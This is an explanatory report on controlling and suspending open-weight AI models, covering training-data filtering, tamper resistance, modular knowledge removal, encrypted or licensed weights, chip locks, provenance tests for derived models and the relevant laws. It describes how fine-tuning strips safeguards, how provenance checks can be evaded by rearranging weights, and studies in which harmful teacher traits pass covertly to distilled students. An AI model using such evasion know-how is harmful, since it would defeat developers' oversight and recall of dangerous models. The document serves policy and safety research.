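A model learns little about a subject that is missing from its training data. Developers can therefore filter the data before training begins, using a program that checks each document and removes any hazardous material it finds. OpenAI did this for its open-weight models. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying it removed harmful content "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

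The results of filtering training data depend on the subject and on how well the developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one that found it ineffective for gpt-oss. The effect seems to last when developers remove an entire scientific field, but not when they remove a narrow topic or filter out rude text to make a model polite. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, because the same knowledge is used for attack and defence.

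One method of filtering training data used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool can look for such papers itself, although it may search less well than one whose training covered the field.

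### Training a model to resist changes

With enough effort, anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to increase that effort. For example, the developer may simulate attempts to retrain the model and adjust the weights until those attempts progress slowly.

Developers of these methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best models withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so finding suitable training material might be a bigger obstacle than the training itself. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for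 Open-Weight Safety* (2026) establishes fundamental theoretical limits on methods that work by slowing harmful retraining, and recommends research on encryption and model structure instead.

Tamper resistance would not yet help some developers. The Next Web reports that, in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove.

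### Cutting out part of a model

AE Studio and Anthropic have tested a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can then delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. If *x* is what enters the layer, the output is:

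*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + …

*E*₁ is the general part, which is always on. Every other *E* is a module, and its *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, ordinary text updates the general part. A batch of virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general part (about half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. With four modules, a single training run produces a model with 16 possible combinations of subjects.

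The researchers first tried this on two million children's stories, treating a few story topics as if they were dangerous. They scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.61 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model that has completed 61% of its training.

| Stories | Separate models trained on filtered data | GRAM |
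|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One removed topic (deadlines) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The score for the removed topic is well above zero because a story about a deadline uses mostly the same words as any other story. Later tests covered virology, hacking, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. The difference between keeping and removing a subject grew with model size.

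GRAM works better than filtering when labels are imperfect, which matters because no developer can label every dangerous document in trillions of words. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). They suspect that once a module has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on its subject also changes mainly that module.

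The researchers also tried to restore the deleted knowledge by retraining on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this roughly as well as filtering did, while the retraining mostly undid a method that suppressed the knowledge after training. This was a modest attack, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

With GRAM, a developer of open models can get two products from one training run. The developer can publish the model without the sensitive modules and offer the complete version to approved customers on its own servers. The sensitive modules then stay closed, so a suspension can still cover them. Filtering would require training two models, so GRAM would roughly halve the training cost. The published model is less open, however, because a virologist who needs the missing module has to apply to the developer, which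 decides who gets access.

Nobody has shown that this works in a leading model. Kimi K3 has about 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the tests. The tests measured how well models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues did not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would spread the knowledge back into the general part.

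*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses that question using a mixture-of-experts model, the same type as K3. The method moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts and then trains the whole model to follow instructions. The part of the model that selects experts keeps sending hazardous text to the same ones, so new hazardous knowledge collects mainly there. The developer removes those experts before publishing the model.

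All these methods require the developer to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous. They would not help if a released model turned out to damage other people's systems while doing ordinary work, because the fault would not come from its knowledge of any single subject. Stopping that model would require control over whether it runs at all.

### Weights that need permission to run

Several designs would give a developer or chipmaker that control. Each has a deadline.

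| Design | What the model needs in order to run | Latest time to introduce it | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | A key, released only to approved chips | Before any plain copy gets out | Choice of hardware and a view of the weights |
| Renewable licence | A new permit every few days or weeks | Before any plain copy gets out | Certainty that the model will run next month |
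| Split model | Layers that stay on the developer's server | Before the missing layers get out | Working offline |
| Chip limits | A chip whose permit is still valid | Before the chips are sold | Control over their own hardware |

Encrypted weights could work as follows:

1. The developer scrambles the file and publishes it. Without the key it is useless.
2. A user loads it onto an approved chip, which has a secret code built in at the factory and an area of memory that its owner cannot read.
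3. The chip sends the developer a signed message that identifies it and the software it is running.
4. The developer checks the message and sends back the key in a form that only this chip can open.
5. The chip unscrambles the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

To suspend the model, the developer stops sending keys. If the software lets users fine-tune the model without seeing the unencrypted weights, their versions can carry the same lock, which is an advantage over trying to find them afterwards.

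The lock has to withstand people who own the chip and can take it apart. If one of them extracts the plain weights, the file can spread as LLaMA did. A leak would take much more skill than it did with LLaMA, because Meta gave each approved researcher a file they could copy, and users of a locked model would never hold one. Casper and colleagues note that software companies already tie programs to secure hardware, but they doubt that this would suit open models. They say the specialised equipment may be too expensive for smaller developers, and they expect the approach to help only in niche uses.

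Another form of encryption, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt questions for it. Every question would then need the developer's help, so the developer could stop the model immediately. This would work on ordinary chips. However, existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

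In a split model, users run most of the layers on their own computers and the developer runs the rest. This needs no special chips, but the two computers must communicate for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would include 50 seconds of waiting. Withholding only a few layers is also unsafe, because attackers could easily reconstruct a small missing portion in tests on small models. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold.

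### How long a permit should last

A chip that already has its key could keep using it after the developer stops issuing new ones. A renewable licence prevents this by making the permission expire. The chip needs its own protected clock, or a counter of the calculations it has done, because the computer's owner can set an ordinary clock back.

Short licences make a suspension quicker but the model less reliable. If a licence lasts *L* days and renewal dates are evenly spread, 1/*L* of copies need renewal each day. The table compares a deliberate suspension with an accidental two-day failure of the developer's licence server.

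| Licence length | Copies still running a week after a suspension | Copies stopped by a two-day failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 100% |
| 7 days | 0% | 29% |
| 30 days | 77% | 7% |
| 90 days | 92% | 2% |

A seven-day licence looks like a reasonable compromise for most businesses, though a hospital might need longer. Renewing each licence well before it expired would protect users from short failures, but it would also let every copy run longer after a real suspension. It would help to vary the licence length by customer. The developer could give a hospital 90 days and an unknown customer one day, provided it was willing to check who its customers were.

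A developer cannot add licences of this kind to a model that is already public. If Moonshot published a locked version of K3, anyone who had the old files could keep using them.

### Limits built into chips

A chipmaker could put the licence in the chip instead of the model. A small protected circuit would count the chip's calculations and stop or slow the chip when its permit ran out. This is the only design here that could affect weights that are already public, because it works regardless of which file the chip is running. For the same reason, refusing to renew permits would also stop weather forecasts, medical imaging and every harmless model on the same chips.

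A more selective chip would have to identify the model. If it blocked a list of forbidden files, it would miss altered copies, as a hub's fingerprint check would. If it ran only approved models, it would block altered copies, but also a student's experiment or a small company's new model until somebody approved it. That would reduce openness far more than locking one dangerous model, and would give whoever kept the list great power over AI research.

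Limits built into new chips also don't affect old ones. Suppose every AI chip sold from January 2027 had a lock, total computing power doubled each year, and no old chips wore out. By January 2030, seven-eighths of all computing power would be on locked chips, but the unlocked eighth would equal the entire supply in January 2027. Sixteen unlocked H200s are enough to run K3 at full quality, so an attacker could look for second-hand ones. Like the chip clause, locks would do more to limit enormous fleets of agents, which would increasingly need new chips.

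A manufacturer might be able to add some limits to existing chips by updating their built-in software. That would work only on chips that already had the necessary protected circuits, and only if their owners installed the update. Owners who wanted to ignore a suspension would have good reason not to install it.

### Whether anyone would choose a locked model

A lock removes much of what attracts people to open weights. A locked model would not suit a hospital that wants a local fallback no outsider can revoke. Researchers could ask the model questions but could not freely examine or change its weights. A government could also order the developer to stop renewing foreigners' licences, much as the United States ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5.

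Customers worried about this could choose another developer's unlocked model, so developers would have to adopt locks together for the most capable models, perhaps as part of the release clause.

Casper and colleagues do not count locked, split or homomorphically encrypted models as open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They discuss such models as possible steps towards a full release. For instance, during a 90-day waiting period before publication, a developer could offer a locked model with seven-day licences instead of only a closed service. Hospitals could then test the model on their own servers. If someone found a serious danger during that period, the developer could stop renewing licences, and every copy would stop working within a week unless someone had broken the lock.

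## How a pledge could define and bind fine-tuned and derived models

A lock can carry over to a model's fine-tuned versions, but only if the developer added it before release. If a model's weights are already public, the signatories to a pledge would have to agree which altered versions to suspend, and then identify them under other names.

### One model and five descendants

Suppose a developer publishes Heron, an invented model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Other people then make five models from it:

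- Heron-4bit is a compressed copy.
- Heron-Law is a fine-tune, trained further on 100 million tokens of contracts.
- Heron-Mix is a merge. Its maker averaged Heron's weights with those of a medical model, which another company had trained from an early version of Heron.
- Wren is a distilled model. Its developer took a 30-billion-weight model of its own and trained it on 2 billion tokens of Heron's answers.
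- Wren-Chat is a fine-tune of Wren that refuses to help with hacking.

Heron turns out to score 60% on a hacking test, and the pledge sets the danger level for that test at 50%. The table shows which descendants each of three possible definitions would cover. The scores are invented.

| Model | Contains Heron's weights | Contains them, with less than a third of Heron's training compute added | Scores at least 50% |
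|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-4bit | Covered | Covered | Covered (58%) |
| Heron-Law | Covered | Covered | Covered (57%) |
| Heron-Mix | Covered | Covered | Not covered (41%) |
| Wren | Not covered | Not covered | Covered (52%) |
| Wren-Chat | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered (44%) |

A definition based on descent from Heron's weights misses Wren, which is above the danger level but shares no weights with Heron. It also covers Heron-Mix, which lost much of Heron's hacking ability in the merge. Signatories could add every model trained on Heron's answers, but people post those answers online, and other developers collect them without knowing where they came from. Within a year, this broader definition might cover most new models.

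The compute rule gives the same results as plain descent for all five models, and would differ only if somebody retrained Heron on an enormous scale. Training Heron-Law took 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.0005% of the compute used to train Heron, and its maker would need almost 7 trillion tokens to reach a third of Heron's compute. A company that paid for this much training would have a new model under the rule, even if that model could still do everything that made Heron dangerous.

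Only a definition based on measured capability covers Wren. Wren-Chat scores low because it refuses tasks, not because it lacks skill, so this definition misses it unless testers remove the refusals first. The definition also covers models unrelated to Heron, which is correct if the danger is hacking ability but a mistake if the developers are suspending Heron over a fault specific to Heron.

Testing is slower than checking a name against a list, but it is not prohibitively expensive. AISI's network test cost $46 per run with GLM-5.2. At that rate, ten runs on each of 1,000 descendants would cost $460,000.

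A pledge could combine descent with testing. On the first day, signatories would stop everything that contained Heron's weights. The makers of Heron-Mix and similar models could then get them released by passing the test. Distilled models would go on the list one at a time, after testers had examined them. Heron-Mix's users would lose their model for a few weeks without good reason, and Wren would keep running until somebody tested it.

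### Recognising a descendant

Many derived models don't name the model they came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million repositories by July 2026, state no parent. When a model does name a parent, nobody checks that the claim is true.

Their tool compares the models' weights. Fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights very little, so a descendant's weights remain close to its parent's. The tool samples the same positions in both files and calculates how similar the samples are. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. Identical weights score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A four-bit copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

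On a small benchmark, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 descendants and wrongly matched none of 107 pairs of unrelated models. With so few cases, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%, and the tool could be missing a fifth of descendants. The score excludes two harder cases. The tool found no match for a model whose makers had added layers, and it gave no verdict on a copy in a compression format it couldn't unpack.

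It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the proportions of its three parents, the estimates were within about one percentage point. But the method needs a list of possible parents, and two closely related parents are hard to tell apart. For example, the medical model in Heron-Mix comes from an early version of Heron, so it would look much like a descendant of the suspended version.

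Other tests make more mistakes. *SELF* (2025) compared three methods on 65 models from seven families, setting each to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models as related. The best method identified 97.9% of related models, and the others identified 88.8% and 62.7%. All three missed a merged model that contained a very small share of its parent.

An error rate of 1% is too high for a model hub to act on automatically. Suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face descend from Heron. The best of the three methods would find 979 of them but also flag 1,990 unrelated models, so two-thirds of the flagged models would be false positives. The hub would need a second test, or a person to review each flagged model, before it took anything down.

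None of this works if a host refuses to share the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's responses to prompts. It sends random pieces of text to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated models, then counts how often the suspect predicts the same next word as each of the others. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, it is probably a descendant. On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true pairs, and between 90% and 95% of its reported matches were correct. Such a test might have exposed the WizardLM-2 copy that OctoAI was serving under another name. However, the largest model tested had only 4 billion weights, and reported matches would be less reliable on a hub where true descendants were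 rarer.

Most of these methods look for a single parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that returns a set of all likely ancestors at a chosen level of confidence. This suits merged models and long chains of fine-tuning. Its benchmark had 455 models.

No comparison of weights can identify Wren's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible" to such methods, because the student's weights have no link to the teacher's. People can also disguise a true descendant by rearranging its weights so that the model behaves identically but a direct comparison fails. modelDNA checks for some rearrangements, but it is not claimed to withstand large-scale retraining. Nikolić and colleagues did not test against people trying to hide a model's origin.

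Provenance tests would therefore be most useful for finding copies that nobody has tried to hide, such as an unlabelled upload or a fine-tune whose maker has left the company. Better records would make many tests unnecessary. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that every published model carry a record of its "heritage", which each new developer would extend. It also proposes that developers test safety again after any fine-tuning. Hosts could require such a record before accepting a customer's upload.

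A pledge also needs someone to settle disputes over whether one model derives from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. Under a pledge, the outcome of a dispute like that would decide whether thousands of customers lost their service.

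### Whether a descendant inherits the fault

Descent matters most when developers suspend a model for a fault, because they need to know which other models share it. Heron-4bit almost certainly shares the fault, since compression changes each weight only slightly. A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its parent's behaviour, but it can be worse than its parent. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

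For distilled models, the evidence comes mainly from experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a student model on the result. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although this training data never mentioned them. The same procedure also passed on harmful behaviour.

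How much of a teacher model's behavior passes to a student model depends on the amount of training data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave a teacher an "evil" instruction and trained students on its filtered, unrelated output. On a set of 300 questions, unsafe answers rose from 2.0% in a comparison model to 10.7% in students trained on 10,000 examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. A developer who checked a small trial run could therefore miss a fault that appeared in the full-sized one.

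Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that hidden traits can pass between models that started from different random weights, though usually much more weakly than between models that started from the same ones. The original experiments had found no such transfer, which would have been reassuring about Wren. In the 2026 study, they trained thousands of small student models on numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal. They then counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than did any of the comparison students, which were trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

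| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

(The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models.)

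Effects this small are easy to miss, which may explain why other researchers disagree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model for three animals. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports transfer between different models, but substantially less than within one model.

The effect may also be fragile within a single model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model about a fortieth of the size, so the question remains unsettled.

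Nief and colleagues also found that a student model's answers depend on the wording around the question. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the question followed the standard instruction from its training, and in 12.9% when nothing preceded the question. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. A tester who used the wrong instruction could therefore pass a model that had inherited a fault.

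Wren is more likely to pick up Heron's fault by learning from examples of it. If the fault is breaking into other systems to finish a task, for instance, Heron's answers may include examples of this. Wren's developer could filter them out, and this would probably remove most of the risk because Wren started from a different model. Filtering would be much less reliable if the developer had trained an early version of Heron on Heron's answers. It doesn't help in another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that harmful behaviour passes on this way too.

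A pledge could presume that a distilled model has its teacher's fault if both began from the same base model, and require evidence if they did not. That presumption is based on experiments with implanted preferences and instructions. Nobody has shown how readily a fault that arose on its own in a leading model would pass to another company's model.

### What existing laws cover

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have created a shutdown duty for derivatives. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, about eight times Heron's training. It listed four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, a fine-tuned copy, and a copy combined with other software.

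Compressed copies and fine-tunes fit that list, and merges probably do. Wren would not, because it isn't a copy of anything. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuning also leaves out a $500 fine-tune, because it covers only those that used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than $10 million. That may have been a drafting error. Anyone who exceeded both figures would have become a developer, with a separate duty to be able to shut the new model down.

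The broad definition would have made little difference in a suspension, because a "full shutdown" meant stopping the model and its derivatives only where they were "controlled by a developer". Heron's developer would have had to stop the copies on its own servers, but a law firm running Heron-Law could have kept using it.

The text of the European Union's AI Act has no such limit. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Providers of open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron is just over that threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

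It is hard to find someone who can carry out a recall. The Commission treats a person who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The maker of Heron-Law used far less, so a recall under Article 93 would be addressed to Heron's developer, who can only delete a web page and ask people to stop using the model. The one-third rule comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding, and it was meant to spare small businesses paperwork, not to decide which copies should stop in an emergency. If a pledge used the same rule to decide which makers have duties, almost no fine-tuner would have any.

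The rule also treats the original developer differently. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that when developers fine-tune their own model, the result always counts as the same model, however much computing power they use. A pledge with this rule would stop a developer from escaping a suspension by renaming Heron, and would keep a repaired Heron offline until someone formally released it.

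The United States has a voluntary pre-release review of leading models, in which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days. Open-weight models were exempt when officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August 2026. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the administration was considering including them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it was still secret. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption was still in place in December.

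Some developers of open models dislike the exemption. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. But Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, so they offer little guidance on suspending a derived model.

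### Whether a developer can revoke a licence

For many models like Heron, the developer can't stop descendants by withdrawing the original model's licence. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't mention revocation. Lawyers disagree about whether that means it can be revoked, but a company that had built a product in reliance on the licence would have a good argument against losing it. Developers can always change the terms for future downloads, but the new terms don't affect copies people already have.

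Some licences let the developer end a user's permission if the user breaks the terms. Meta's Llama licence does this and also requires the user to delete the model. The developer can't use such a clause against a law firm that has obeyed every term, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

New licences could include a suspension clause. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a partial precedent, since it calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Heron's developer could have gone further and required users to stop running the model whenever the pledge's technical body listed it, and to impose the same condition on anyone who received a derivative. A licence can also cover distillation. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 require anyone who distributes a model trained on its outputs to begin the new model's name with "Llama". A similar term would have required Wren's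 name to begin with "Heron", making the model much easier to find.

Such a clause would bind companies that worry about being sued. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences can do much more, and point to reports that Chinese researchers used Llama for military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it. Copyright also may not protect weights, since a computer calculates them and no person writes them. If it doesn't, the developer has a claim only against people who accepted the terms, not against a stranger who got the file from someone else.

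### Antitrust law

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains how the antitrust risk that Alaga and Schuett warned of applies to an agreement to stop developing new models. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements among competitors to limit output. A suspension would probably look even more like a limit on output than a pause in development does, because the companies would be withdrawing products that customers were already paying for.

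Safety may not be a defence even where a court does weigh benefits and harms. In 1978 an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this. A company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and a promise from the federal government not to sue would not stop states from suing.

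The legal risk depends on the design. A company that suspends its own model under public pressure is fairly safe because it has agreed to nothing. If each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company would still have to stop selling its product when another's failed a test. A formal pledge carries the most risk because the features that make it credible, which are notice to rivals, verification and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

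Felstead does not discuss hosts, but if they all dropped Heron on the same day, its developer could accuse them of a group boycott, an agreement among companies to shut out a rival. Several large hosts compete with the developers of open models. Google and Amazon develop their own models, and Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder.

Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas, decided in 1961, is an uncomfortably close precedent. A manufacturer complained that a trade association had refused its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas to burners without one. The association said its tests were about safety and quality, while the manufacturer said they were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because such a boycott could be automatically illegal. In 1985 it narrowed that rule, mainly to groups that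 dominate their market or control something a competitor needs. A few small hosts might escape the narrower rule, but the largest cloud companies acting together might not, because they own the kind of hardware a trillion-weight model needs.

Hosts could lower the risk by keeping competitors out of the decision. An independent body would run published tests and apply them equally to the hosts' own models. Heron's developer could appeal, and each host would decide for itself whether to follow the list. Leaving that choice to each host weakens the pledge, because one host can keep serving Heron while rivals that stop lose the business.

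The rules on derivatives increase the legal risk, because a mistake would hurt a company that had done nothing wrong. If a provenance test wrongly identified a start-up's model as a descendant of Heron and every large host dropped it, the start-up could lose most of its customers in a day. The start-up would have good reason to sue the hosts, and would use the test's known error rate as part of its evidence.

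Felstead would prefer a law that requires companies to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He considers this the solution least likely to happen soon. A law could protect hosts in the same way if it required them to remove the models on an official list. It could also define "derivative", so companies wouldn't have to agree on a definition among themselves.
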